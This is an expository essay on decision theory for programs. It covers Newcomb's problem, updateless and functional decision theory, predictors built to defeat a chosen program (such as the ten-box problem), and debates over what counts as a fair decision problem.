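# Perfectly rational programs and opponents who know their code

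## Newcomb's problem for programs, and what "best program" can mean

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between actions when the results are uncertain. Philosophers, economists and statisticians developed it with people in mind, and nobody can look inside a person to see what they will choose next. A computer program, however, is a fixed piece of code that takes a description of a situation and returns an action, sometimes using random numbers. Anyone who has the code can often find out what the program will do before it acts, by reading the code or running a second copy.

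Someone who knows a program's code may also set the problem it faces, and can then make the payoffs depend on what the program will do. So for any program, there seems to be a situation in which it does badly while some simple rival does well. If so, no program is best in every situation, and it is no longer obvious what "perfectly rational" means for a program. The argument grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes that predates the interest in programs and that philosophers still dispute.

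### Two boxes and a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, and Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone, or both. Some time earlier a predictor studied the agent and forecast the choice. On a forecast of one box, the predictor put the million into the opaque box; on a forecast of two, the predictor left it empty. The predictor has a good record and has now gone away, and the agent knows all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the four possible results:

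| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the bottom row pays $1,000 more than the top row in either column. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't change that.

The argument for taking one box rests on the predictor's accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Someone who takes only the opaque box then expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Someone who takes both expects 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is barely better than chance.

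Nozick noted that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide about evenly over which answer is right. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

Much of the debate is between two decision theories, which are general rules for choosing an action in each decision problem. Under causal decision theory, an agent compares the payoffs it would expect if something outside it set its action to each option. Setting the action now cannot change what the predictor put in the box yesterday. Whatever the chance that the million is there, the agent therefore expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes, so it takes both.

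Under evidential decision theory, an agent compares the payoffs it would expect on learning that it had taken each action. Learning that it had left the $1,000 behind would be strong evidence that the opaque box contains the large prize, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

Updateless decision theory is newer and comes from people who were thinking about software. Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) that an agent should choose its code's output by considering what follows from that output everywhere the code, or something equivalent to it, runs. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes policies. It defines the best agent as the one whose whole mapping from observations to actions looks best according to the beliefs it held before observing anything. In Newcomb's problem, the output of the agent's code appears in both the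 forecast and the choice, so the updateless agent takes one box.

Evidential decision theory gives the same answer, but the two theories differ on other problems. Dai's example is a coin toss. On heads, a predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. An agent that reasons from having already seen heads has nothing to gain by paying. But before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so the updateless agent pays.

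### Choosing an act and choosing a program

One-boxers point out that they are the ones who leave with the million. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky (2008) generalizes this into the principle that rational agents should win, and concludes that a theory has something wrong with it if its followers predictably end up poorer. Two-boxers reject this argument. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing about Yudkowsky and Soares, objects to their measuring the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how well it pays. Schwarz thinks it is simply a fact about the case that most people who choose rationally leave with $1,000 and most who choose irrationally leave with a million.

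Much of this disagreement disappears for programs, however. Both camps accept that an agent who could commit itself to one box before the forecast ought to do so, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. A programmer who writes code before the predictor inspects it can make such a commitment, so causal and evidential theorists can agree on which program to install, at least here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar reconciliation, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though the act itself is irrational. Anyone who agrees with Schwarz can still deny that the best program to install is therefore the rational one, but they still need to explain what a perfectly rational program would be, if not one that does best in some sense.

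Programs also remove an old doubt about whether Newcomb's problem could ever arise. Neal argues that predicting a person almost perfectly would require simulating that person's thoughts, which is impossible with present technology and perhaps with any technology. To simulate a program, the predictor only needs to run the same code.

### The problem as code

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes Newcomb's problem as a program. An environment is everything outside the agent that turns its behaviour into a payoff; when the environment is itself a program, the usual word for it is a universe. Here the universe is U() and the agent is A(), which returns 1 for "take one box" and 2 for "take both". With the variables renamed, it comes to this:

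```
def U():
    clear = 1000
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0   # forecast
    if A() == 1:                          # choice
        return opaque
    return clear + opaque
```

U calls A twice. The call on the forecast line represents the predictor, and the call on the choice line is the agent's action. If A always returns 1, the forecast is 1, so the opaque box gets $1,000,000. The choice is also 1, so U returns 1,000,000. If A always returns 2, the forecast is 2, so the opaque box stays empty. The choice is also 2, so U returns 1,000 + 0 = 1,000.

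Only two of the four results in the table have appeared. A program without random numbers, called twice on the same input, returns the same thing twice, so no such program ever gets the $1,001,000 or the $0. The argument for two boxes compares results within a column, and in each column one of the two results is now out of reach. (A program with fresh random numbers at each call can reach all four. If it returns 1 with probability p, it earns 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p = 1.)

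A causal theorist can still argue that 2 is the better output because A, when it chooses, is the call on the choice line, and the forecast line has already run. But nothing in A's input shows which call it is. Neal similarly argues that a person who might be the predictor's simulation has a *causal* reason to take one box, since the simulation's choice determines whether that box is filled. Neal's argument assumes that a simulated person is conscious in the way a real one is. The argument about code requires only that both lines call the same A and that A aims at the same final payoff in each call.

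A cannot work out its answer by running U and looking at the result, because U itself runs A. U calls A on its forecast line, that call runs U again, which calls A again, and so on without end. No call ever returns, so U never fills the boxes and A never acts.

A can still read U without running it. If U calls A by name, A could replace both calls with 1, compute the payoff, do the same with 2, and return whichever number gave the higher payoff. This fails if the predictor keeps a rewritten copy of A under another name, because the substitution misses the copy. In Slepnev's earlier post, *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), A instead searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements such as "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000", and returns the action with the highest payoff it has proved. In Newcomb's problem both statements follow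 from the text of U alone, and A returns 1.

This procedure is odd because A will return only one number, so one of the two "if" clauses is false. In ordinary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a simple proof-searching agent that must choose between $5 and $10. Given enough time to search, it proves that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, so it takes the $5. The statement it proved is then true, but only because the agent never takes the $10. Slepnev's 2011 post blocks such proofs by adding a rule that A immediately takes any action the formal system proves it will not take. As long as the system proves only truths, it can then never prove that A will not take some action.

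Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace the trouble to the notion of a best *action*. A deterministic program in a deterministic universe takes exactly one action, and it is hard to say what would have happened had it taken another. They note that evidential reasoning can break down completely here, because the other action has probability zero and an expectation conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. One can compare *programs* without this difficulty by putting a different program in A's place, running U, and reading off the resulting number.

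### Four things "best" can mean

In 2010, Slepnev wanted a single agent that would get high payoffs in many different universes without knowing beforehand what they looked like. Judging whether someone has succeeded requires a standard. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim that one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Claims about the best program have the same problem. Let V(A, U) be the payoff that universe U returns when program A is in place. Then "A is the best program" can mean at least four things.

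It may mean that A is **best in one environment**: no other program B has V(B, U) greater than V(A, U) for that particular U. This standard is easy to meet. In Newcomb's problem, the one-line program "return 1" meets it without doing any reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who rewards exactly the agents that pick whichever action comes first in the alphabet. No program can beat the alphabetical rule in that environment, but nobody would call the rule rational for that reason, though one may well object that such a predictor is unfair.

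A much stronger reading is that A is **dominant**, meaning that V(A, U) is at least V(B, U) for every rival B and every environment U under consideration. If a dominant program existed, anyone who installed it would have no reason to regret the choice, whatever the environment turned out to be.

Program A is **Pareto optimal** if no other program does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every dominant program is Pareto optimal, but a Pareto optimal program need not be dominant, and many programs may be Pareto optimal.

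Finally, A may be **best on average under a prior**. A prior is a probability distribution over environments, fixed before any evidence. A is best under it if no other program has a higher average V, weighted by those probabilities. Dai's proposal already had this form, with a probability for each possible universe program. If every environment has positive probability, a program that is best on average is also Pareto optimal, because a program that did at least as well in every environment and better in some would have a higher average.

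Two programs and two environments are enough to show how these readings differ. Let U be Newcomb's problem, and let U′ be the same code with the forecast reversed, so that the million goes into the opaque box when A returns 2. Suppose for now that the program receives the same description in both environments and cannot distinguish them.

| | U (Newcomb) | U′ (reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| Always return 1 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
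| Always return 2 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Each program is best in one column, so neither is dominant. Both are Pareto optimal, and so is a program that flips a coin at each call, which averages $500,500 in either environment. Pareto optimality rules out a program that crashes and gets nothing in both environments, but it does not rank the other three. A prior over the environments makes it possible to choose among them. If U has a probability above 50.05%, "always return 1" has the higher average, and below that "always return 2" does. This figure is the same as the break-even accuracy in Newcomb's problem because, for these two programs, a predictor who is right with probability R is equivalent to a lottery that gives U with probability R and U′ otherwise. However, the answer now depends on the prior, which somebody has to supply.

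The table assumes that the program cannot tell which universe it is in. If it can read the universe's source, a third program becomes possible, which returns 1 when it finds U and 2 when it finds U′. This program earns $1,000,000 in U and $1,001,000 in U′, and is dominant over this pair. So a best program can exist even when different environments reward different actions, because a program that can identify its environment from the source can adapt to it.

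But U and U′ are fixed texts, and their author wrote them without any particular agent in mind. A predictor who has the clever reader's source code can write a new universe that contains a copy of that program and makes the payoffs depend on what the copy returns. If environments can depend in this way on the program they test, which of the four readings of "perfectly rational", if any, is still possible?

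## A predictor that hides the prize from one chosen program

The crudest way to defeat a program is to penalize it for being that program. *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), by the LessWrong contributor drnickbone, begins with such a problem, called Discrimination. It targets timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of updateless decision theory. Like an updateless agent, a TDT agent chooses its code's output everywhere the code runs. The problem uses Newcomb's two boxes, with $1,000 in the transparent one. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent runs TDT and otherwise puts $1,000,000 in it. A TDT agent can get at most $1,000, while any other agent can take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

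This is poor evidence against TDT, because two agents could both take both boxes, for the same reasons, and one would leave with about a thousand times as much as the other. A problem can also be rigged against any algorithm. A commenter on *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015), a later post about similar problems, imagines a world in which a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run a given algorithm, before the algorithm can act. Since every algorithm does badly in some such world, doing badly there doesn't count against any particular one. Instead, drnickbone wanted a problem in which the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes, and in which TDT still earns less than its rivals.

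### A copy of the target fills the box

In Problem 1, the predictor, who has always been truthful, tells the player that before they came in, it simulated this same problem with a TDT agent in the player's place. The predictor then filled the boxes as in Newcomb's problem, using the simulated agent's choice as the forecast, but it does not reveal that choice.

Let T be the target program and A the program that is actually playing. The universe is then:

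```
def U():
    clear = 1000
    opaque = 1000000 if T() == 1 else 0   # forecast
    if A() == 1:                          # choice
        return opaque
    return clear + opaque
```

This code differs from the code for Newcomb's problem only in the forecast line, which always calls T instead of the player. When T plays, the forecast line and the line that runs the player call the same program, so T faces exactly Newcomb's problem, returns 1 and gets $1,000,000. When any other program plays, the forecast line still calls T, which returns 1, so the opaque box is full whatever the player does, and the program "return 2" gets $1,001,000.

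T cannot fix this by changing its answer. If T returned 2, it would get the same amount as every rival that took both boxes, but that amount would be $1,000, so T would lose $999,000. The gap is only $1,000 here, but the predictor can put any sum below a million in the transparent box. With $999,999 in it, a rival that takes both boxes gets almost twice what T gets.

One commenter proposed counting the simulated agent's winnings too, which would give TDT $2,000,000 in all. But the universe above returns a single payoff, and the predictor can stop the simulation once it has the simulated agent's choice, without paying that agent anything.

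One question drnickbone raises is whether a TDT agent that expected Problem 1 would rewrite itself to follow causal decision theory. A commenter answers that it would not, because the simulated agent would also rewrite itself and take both boxes, leaving only $1,000 for the real one. That is correct if the simulation starts before the rewriting. But if the forecast line already contains T's old code, rewriting doesn't change what is in the opaque box and gains the agent $1,000.

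The phrase "an agent running TDT" is also ambiguous, since many programs could implement the theory. Commenters on the post discuss two of them, Alice and Bob, which are identical except for a comment in the source code that gives the program's name. Suppose the predictor reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice can't tell whether it is the simulation, so it takes one box. Bob sees that its comment is different, infers that it is not the simulation, and takes both. So one program can win in Problem 1 even though another that implements the same theory loses. This doesn't help much, because the predictor can equally well simulate Bob, and then Alice wins.

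Telling programs apart so finely might also have a drawback. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Programs that treat a stray comment as proof that they are different might betray their near-copies. The commenter who proposed Alice and Bob thinks this is avoidable. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice examines Bob and Bob examines Alice, so their situations mirror each other and they can expect to act alike. In Problem 1, the simulated Alice faces her own code while Bob faces Alice's, and a program could detect this difference.

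The predictor may also keep the simulated code secret or choose it at random. In one variant, the predictor tosses a coin and simulates a TDT agent on tails and a causal agent on heads. Only the simulated TDT agent takes one box, so the opaque box is full half the time. TDT still earns less, even though the predictor is equally likely to simulate either agent. A TDT player takes one box and averages $500,000, while a causal player takes both and averages ½ × $1,001,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $501,000.

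A commenter objected that the causal agent is the one making the mistake. If causal agents took one box too, the opaque box would always be full and everyone would get $1,000,000. Because the causal agent takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty half the time for both it and the TDT agent, and the causal agent only loses slightly less. This seems a fair criticism of causal decision theory. But it doesn't help someone who must install a program in this universe, where both simulated programs are already fixed, because the program that takes both boxes still earns $1,000 more.

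### Ten boxes

Problem 2 is far more damaging to TDT. Exactly one of the boxes numbered 1 to 10 contains $1,000,000. The player may take one box, and gets nothing for taking more. Before the player came in, the predictor simulated a TDT agent on this problem many times, worked out which box it was least likely to take, and put the money there. If there was a tie, the predictor used the lowest-numbered of the tied boxes.

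A commenter pointed out that this argument doesn't depend on TDT. Let T be any program, and let p₁, …, p₁₀ be the probabilities that T takes each box, and only that box, when it receives the description of this problem. These probabilities add up to 1, or to less if T sometimes crashes or takes several boxes, so the smallest is at most 1/10. Let box m be the one with the smallest probability, or the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. The predictor puts the money in box m, so T wins at most 10% of the time. A rival that calculates the same ten probabilities, applies the same tie rule and takes box m always wins.

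T therefore averages at most $100,000, and the rival gets $1,000,000. With n boxes, T averages at most 1/n of the prize, so a thousand boxes would limit its average to $1,000.

Only a program that takes each box with probability 1/10 reaches the 10% bound. All ten boxes then tie, so the money goes into box 1, and the program "return 1" always gets it. A program without random numbers never wins, because it takes one box with probability 1 and the money is always in one of the nine it takes with probability 0.

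The proof does not depend on how T arrives at its probabilities. T may read the source of the universe, recognise its own code there and know this very proof, and the ten probabilities will still add up to at most 1. Reading the source was enough to handle both Newcomb's problem and its reversed version, but it is no use here. Nor does the rival have to be clever. For a given T, m is some fixed number from 1 to 10, so one of the ten programs "return 1", "return 2" and so on always wins, even if nobody can work out which. It follows that no program is dominant if the environments under consideration include a ten-box problem for each program. (There is also a formal version of the general result, in the logic of provability.)

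If we add a line to T that recognises T's ten-box problem and returns m, the new program wins that problem but has a ten-box problem of its own. A commenter compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A consistent system of axioms for arithmetic leaves some sentence unproved, and adding that sentence as an axiom produces a new system with a new unproved sentence.

Commenters found ways to win more than 10% of the time. One was to put a random bit in each TDT agent's source code in advance. Agents with a 0 always take box 1, and agents with a 1 always take box 2. The predictor puts the money in box 2 if it simulates an agent with a 0, and in box 1 if it simulates an agent with a 1. The player wins whenever its own bit differs from the simulated agent's, which happens half the time.

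Another proposal used a digit far into the decimal expansion of π. The program tries to compute the digit and takes box 1 if it is even or box 2 if it is odd. If the program runs out of time, it picks one of the two boxes at random. The simulated copy has unlimited time, so it computes the digit and always takes the box it indicates, and the predictor puts the money in the other. The real player runs out of time, picks at random, and finds the money half the time.

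Both methods work only because the simulated program differs from the player, either in its source code or in the time it has to run. A predictor that uses T's exact code and T's actual time limit defeats them. The agent with a fixed bit never wins. The program that runs out of time takes boxes 1 and 2 with probability ½ each and the other eight with probability 0, so the money goes into box 3 and that program never wins either. Against this predictor, both methods do worse than choosing among the ten boxes with equal probability.

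### What random numbers can hide

Choosing at random is the usual defence against an opponent who can predict one's choices. Problem 3, supplied by a commenter named Nesov, is the case where it works best. One of two boxes contains $100. The predictor has simulated *the player* in this situation and put the money in the box that the simulation did not choose.

A program without random numbers chooses the same box both times and gets nothing. Suppose instead that the program takes the left box with probability p, using fresh random numbers that the predictor cannot see. It wins when its real choice differs from the simulated one, which has probability 2p(1 − p). This is greatest at p = ½, where the program wins half the time and averages $50. Another commenter gave everyday versions, such as choosing the combination of a safe that a thief will try to guess, and concluded that decision theories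 have to allow random choice. Someone replied that the thought experiment may rule out unpredictability, in which case every player gets nothing whatever it does. The predictor in Problem 3 simulates whoever is playing, so no program can average more than $50.

Now suppose the predictor simulates a fixed target program T instead, and still puts the money in the box the simulation did not choose. If T uses no random numbers, it always loses, and a program that takes the other box always wins. If T tosses a fair coin, its simulated copy is equally likely to have chosen either box, so the money is equally likely to be in either. Every program, including T, then wins half the time, so no program does better than T.

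It fails in the ten-box problem because the predictor doesn't care which box any one simulation happens to choose. The predictor uses the probabilities, which are fixed by T's code, and random numbers hide only the draw. The best possible results in the four cases are as follows, with T choosing evenly among the boxes wherever it is the fixed target:

| Where the money goes | Predictor simulates a fixed target T | Predictor simulates whoever is playing |
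|---|---|---|
| Two boxes: where one simulation did not choose | T wins 50%; a rival wins 50% | No program wins more than 50% |
| Ten boxes: where the simulated program is least likely to choose | T wins 10%; a rival wins 100% | No program wins more than 10% |

The bottom right cell is a ten-box problem in which the predictor always examines the player's own code. The proof of the 10% bound then applies to every program that plays. A program that chooses evenly still loses nine times out of ten, but whoever installed it would have no reason to prefer another. In the bottom left cell the bound applies only to T, and a programmer who knew which environment was coming would install a different program. T's losses show that it is not dominant only when another program would have done better in the same environment.

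The ten-box problem also depends on its tie rule. If the predictor broke ties at random and T chose evenly, the money would be equally likely to be in any box, and a rival would also win only 10% of the time. One commenter hoped to get this result by making the predictor estimate the probabilities from repeated runs. If T chose evenly, the counts would then almost never tie exactly, and luck would determine which box had the lowest count. The reply in the thread was that the predictor could treat the counts as tied if a billion runs showed no significant difference. T might then win slightly more than 10% of the time, for example by favouring box 1 too slightly for the predictor to detect, but "return 1" would still always win.

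Another commenter asked why a predictor with the source code would need to sample, since it can see where the program calls for random numbers. If T uses a limited number of coin tosses, the predictor can list every outcome and count, but such a program cannot reach exactly 10%. Four tosses, for example, have sixteen equally likely outcomes, which don't divide evenly among ten boxes, so some box gets at most one of them and T wins at most 1/16 of the time. A program that may keep tossing without limit can make the probabilities exactly equal, but the list of outcomes is then infinite, and the predictor would have to prove that the probabilities are equal. The fallback proposed in the thread is again to sample and allow a tolerance.

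### Penalising a distribution

The same dispute came up three years later in the comments on *Identity and quining in UDT*. The post's author argued that a program with an independent source of random bits could escape any predictor that penalises a player for matching the target's choice. A commenter, V_V, replied that the predictor can also know the probabilities and penalise any specific distribution over actions.

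The author answered that this depends on whose distribution the predictor measures. If the predictor runs many copies of the player and penalises it when their choices match a distribution written into the problem, the player can read which distribution is forbidden and use another. The predictor could instead measure the distribution of a fixed target, and penalise the player in proportion to how likely the target was to make the player's choice. If the target chooses evenly, every choice then carries the same penalty and all players do equally well. This result does not extend to every problem built on the target's distribution. In the ten-box problem, the target can also choose evenly, but the tie rule still lets a rival win.

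In a harder case, the predictor compares the player's distribution with the target's and penalises the player if the two are close. A rival can avoid the penalty by using almost any other distribution, but the target cannot avoid it, however random its choices are, because its distribution always matches itself.

The proposed solution is for the agent's builder to give it a password, made of random bits, before the predictor copies it. All copies of the agent share the password, but nothing else in the universe has access to it. The agent uses the password to select a distribution, so its copies all use the same one, while the predictor's separate model of the target, which lacks the password, will probably use a different one. V_V objected that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. The author disagreed, since Newcomb's problem and many others remain even if agents may have such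 passwords.

The author is right about that, but this assumes that the predictor can't read the password. A program together with its password is still a fixed piece of code, so a predictor that has all of that code can make it the new target, and the password then doesn't help.

### Does the simulation ever end?

Several commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* suspected that the problems were not well defined. The predictor is truthful, and tells the player that it has already simulated "this problem". The simulated agent must hear the same announcement, or it would be facing a different problem. If the announcement is true in the simulation, there must have been an endless series of earlier simulations. If it is false there, the predictor has lied to the simulated agent.

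This objection applies to the problem's literal wording, but a small change removes it. The predictor can begin by saying that the listener may be one of the simulations, or can say that the boxes are filled exactly as if a TDT agent had faced the problem. No second simulation is needed, because the predictor only needs the simulated agent's choice, and that agent never learns what is in the boxes. In the code for Problem 1, the forecast line calls T once, T returns a number, and the rest of the universe program runs. One commenter pointed out that if the agent is supplied as a program, the predictor and the environment can be written as a program too.

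A related worry was that the problem refers to itself, and that an English description cannot guarantee that a consistent solution exists. The same answer mostly works, because T receives a description of the problem, which may include its own source code, but not its own output. T must still eventually return something. A program that tried to decide by running the whole universe would call itself forever, as explained earlier for Newcomb's problem. Commenters pointed to several formal versions of updateless decision theory that search for proofs instead and have been proven to halt.

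If T might never halt, the predictor may be unable to work out T's probabilities, since no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt. A time limit solves this. One commenter suggested considering strategies that can give an answer whenever they are interrupted, and treating each strategy together with its allotted time as a separate program. The predictor can then run T for exactly that long. The rival can do the same without looping, because it simulates T, not itself. So infinite regress is not a serious objection to either problem when T has a time limit.

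The most persistent objector in the thread argued that a TDT agent should notice that it faces a different problem from the simulated agent. On this view, the simulated agent faces Newcomb's problem and should take one box, while the real agent should take both because its box is already full. But T receives the same input in both places, so it returns the same output, and a version of T that took both boxes would find the opaque box empty. Other commenters suggested tests for being in a simulation, such as checking the stars or counting errors caused by cosmic rays. These would work only if the predictor gave the simulated agent different evidence, and a sealed room is enough to prevent that. The objector eventually agreed that a TDT agent takes one box because it has no other way to get the million, and complained instead that the problem was unfair.

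## A two-box problem aimed at a decision theory, and what makes a problem fair

The complaint of unfairness is easier to judge in a simpler problem than the ten boxes. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) takes any decision theory X and uses it to build a problem in which followers of some other theory do better. An agent may take either of two boxes, but not both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it, and holds $2,000 if X does not. The agent knows all of this.

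Skalse writes "permits" because a theory may count two actions as equally acceptable. If X always permits at least one action, there are three cases:

| X permits | Opaque box holds | A follower of X gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the top two rows, the rival theory Y recommends the opposite of what X recommends. In the bottom row, Y recommends the transparent box. A follower of Y gets $1,000 there, while a follower of X who takes the opaque box with probability p averages $1,000 × (1 − p), which is less unless p = 0.

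The bottom row is the weakest part of the argument, because a follower of X who always takes the transparent box does as well as anyone. Skalse only needs to show that following X doesn't guarantee this. Skalse's remark on the exception is about a follower who is certain to take the opaque box, which Skalse says contains $2,000, but under the rules of the problem that box is empty. Changing X to require the transparent box only produces a new theory that a similar problem can be built against, as happened with the ten boxes.

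Programs don't have this loophole, because a program has a definite probability p of taking the opaque box. Let that box hold $2,000 if p = 0 and nothing otherwise. A program with p = 0 gets $1,000, while a rival that takes the opaque box gets $2,000. A program with p > 0 averages $1,000 × (1 − p), while a rival that takes the other box gets $1,000. So some rival always does strictly better. But the size of the gap is a poor guide to how well the program has done. The program with p = 0 trails by $1,000, but it still gets $1 more than a program with p = 0.001, which averages $999 and trails by only $1.

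Under many decision theories, what an agent should do depends on its beliefs, so two followers of X with different priors might act differently. Skalse therefore builds the prior into the problem, which now targets the theory and the prior together. The opaque box holds $2,000 exactly when X does not permit agents with prior D to take it. Specifying the prior adds nothing when the target is a program, since any prior it uses is already part of its code.

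The assumption that X always permits something excludes some theories. Ratificationism permits only choices the agent would still prefer after learning it had made them, and some problems contain no such choice. Causal decision theory nearly has the same problem here. Suppose X is causal decision theory and the agent knows what it permits. If the theory permits only the transparent box, the opaque box holds $2,000, and taking it would cause a larger gain. If the theory permits the opaque box, that box is empty, and the agent should take the other one. Either way, the agent has a causal reason to reject the theory's verdict. An evidential agent has less trouble with its own version of the problem. It takes the $1,000, because taking the opaque box would show that its theory permits this and hence that the box is empty.

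### The boxes do not depend on the player

Written as code, the problem is this:

```
def U():
    transparent = 1000
    opaque = 0 if X_permits("opaque") else 2000
    if A() == "opaque":
        return opaque
    return transparent
```

The player A runs only on the line that makes the choice. Whoever fills the boxes only has to compute what X permits in this problem, without predicting A or knowing which theory A follows. Skalse argues that this computation must be possible if anyone is to use X at all. Doubts about whether a predictor could exist therefore don't apply to this problem.

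The two-boxer's usual complaint about Newcomb's problem also fails here. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Skalse cites, argues that one-boxers and two-boxers do not have the same options. A one-boxer typically faces a full box and chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a two-boxer typically faces an empty one and chooses between $0 and $1,000. On this view, two-boxers leave with less because the predictor offered them less, and one-boxers still give up $1,000. In Skalse's problem, everyone gets the same offer. If X permits only the transparent box, every player chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, and the follower of X takes the smaller sum.

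### Do predictors reward irrationality?

Joyce's complaint is part of a wider argument that Newcomb's predictor simply rewards irrational people. Anyone can invent a problem that favours a bad theory, such as one that pays agents for following the alphabetical rule. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison between such problems and Newcomb's in defending their own theory, functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of updateless decision theory. Like an updateless agent, an FDT agent chooses its decision function's output by considering the consequences everywhere that function runs or someone reliably predicts it, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

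They argue that the objection "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain why a theory already known to be bad succeeds in one problem. The alphabetical rule, for example, does badly almost everywhere else. Evidential decision theory does badly in the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An evidential agent gives up a pleasure worth $1,000 just to avoid the bad news that smoking would bring. But FDT smokes in that problem and takes one box in Newcomb's, so critics can't use the lesion problem to dismiss the million it wins in Newcomb's. They also can't assume that taking one box is irrational, because that is the question in dispute.

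Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish the predictor problem from the lesion problem in a way that holds even by causal standards. A causal agent would gladly commit in advance to taking one box, but it would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that would not improve its chance of survival.

Their other answer is that an agent gets the million if it predictably takes one box, whatever its reason. This leads them to define a fair problem informally as one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. Yudkowsky explains in *Fair problem class* that paying $10 to anyone who chooses X over Y is fair, but paying only agents who choose X *because* it comes first in the alphabet is unfair, since the payment then depends on the algorithm behind the choice.

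Yudkowsky and Soares concede that any theory loses when someone rigs a problem against it. They claim only that FDT appears to match or beat its rivals in fair problems, and say they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses.

In 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, imagined a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A commenter gave the familiar reply that one can rig a world against any theory. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* likewise appeals to symmetry to defend the notion of a fair problem. The symmetry also holds for Skalse's construction. X's losing problem is no reason to switch to Y, because Y has one too. But Skalse concluded that no theory does at least as well as every other in every problem, and this follows if each theory has one losing problem.

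### Does the definition exclude Skalse's problem?

Let X be FDT. An FDT agent reasons that if its function's output were "opaque", the opaque box would be empty, so it takes the transparent box and gets $1,000. The opaque box then holds $2,000, and an agent that always takes opaque boxes gets it. Both agents have accurate beliefs. Any two agents who take the same box get the same amount, so the problem is fair by the letter of the definition, even though the FDT agent gets less than the other agent.

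Skalse adds that the problem is winnable, and that one can set it up without knowing which theory the player follows. This distinguishes it from a problem like Discrimination, where the predictor checks whether the player follows TDT and, if so, withholds the million.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes any player who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses, while Carl, a causal agent, might win. They find this intuitively unfair to Fiona, and suggest comparing her result with Carl's result in the corresponding game, "act differently from Carl". By that standard, FDT also does well in Skalse's problem, because it gets $1,000 and no theory can get more than that when playing the version aimed at itself.

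They admit, however, that they know of no general, principled way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another. Skalse's problem shows why this is hard. Once X is given, the boxes hold $1,000 and $2,000 whoever plays. An FDT agent that knew only these amounts would take the $2,000. It goes wrong when given the full description because that description ties the boxes' contents to what FDT permits. A fairness test based only on the payoff of each action can't distinguish the two versions.

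A stricter test might allow the payoffs to depend on a theory's output only through the player's own behaviour. Newcomb's problem would pass, because the forecast is about the player. Skalse's problem would fail, because the contents of the box depend on X even when the player follows Y. But many ordinary problems would fail too. If the player's opponent in a prisoner's dilemma follows FDT, the payoffs depend on what FDT recommends, and it would be odd to call the game unfair for that reason.

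Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* lists a case of this kind as an arguable counterexample. Ninety-nine agents that follow logical decision theory (the family to which FDT belongs) and one causal agent play a tournament of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose players cannot tell their opponents apart, and they get 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both betray, and 3 and 0 if one betrays a cooperator. A logical agent finds that 98 of its 99 opponents will choose as it does, so it cooperates and averages 2 × 98/99, or about 1.98. The causal agent betrays 99 cooperators and averages 3, whereas another logical agent in its place would have averaged 2. The causal agent would consider this fair, since any agent that betrayed in its place would also get 3.

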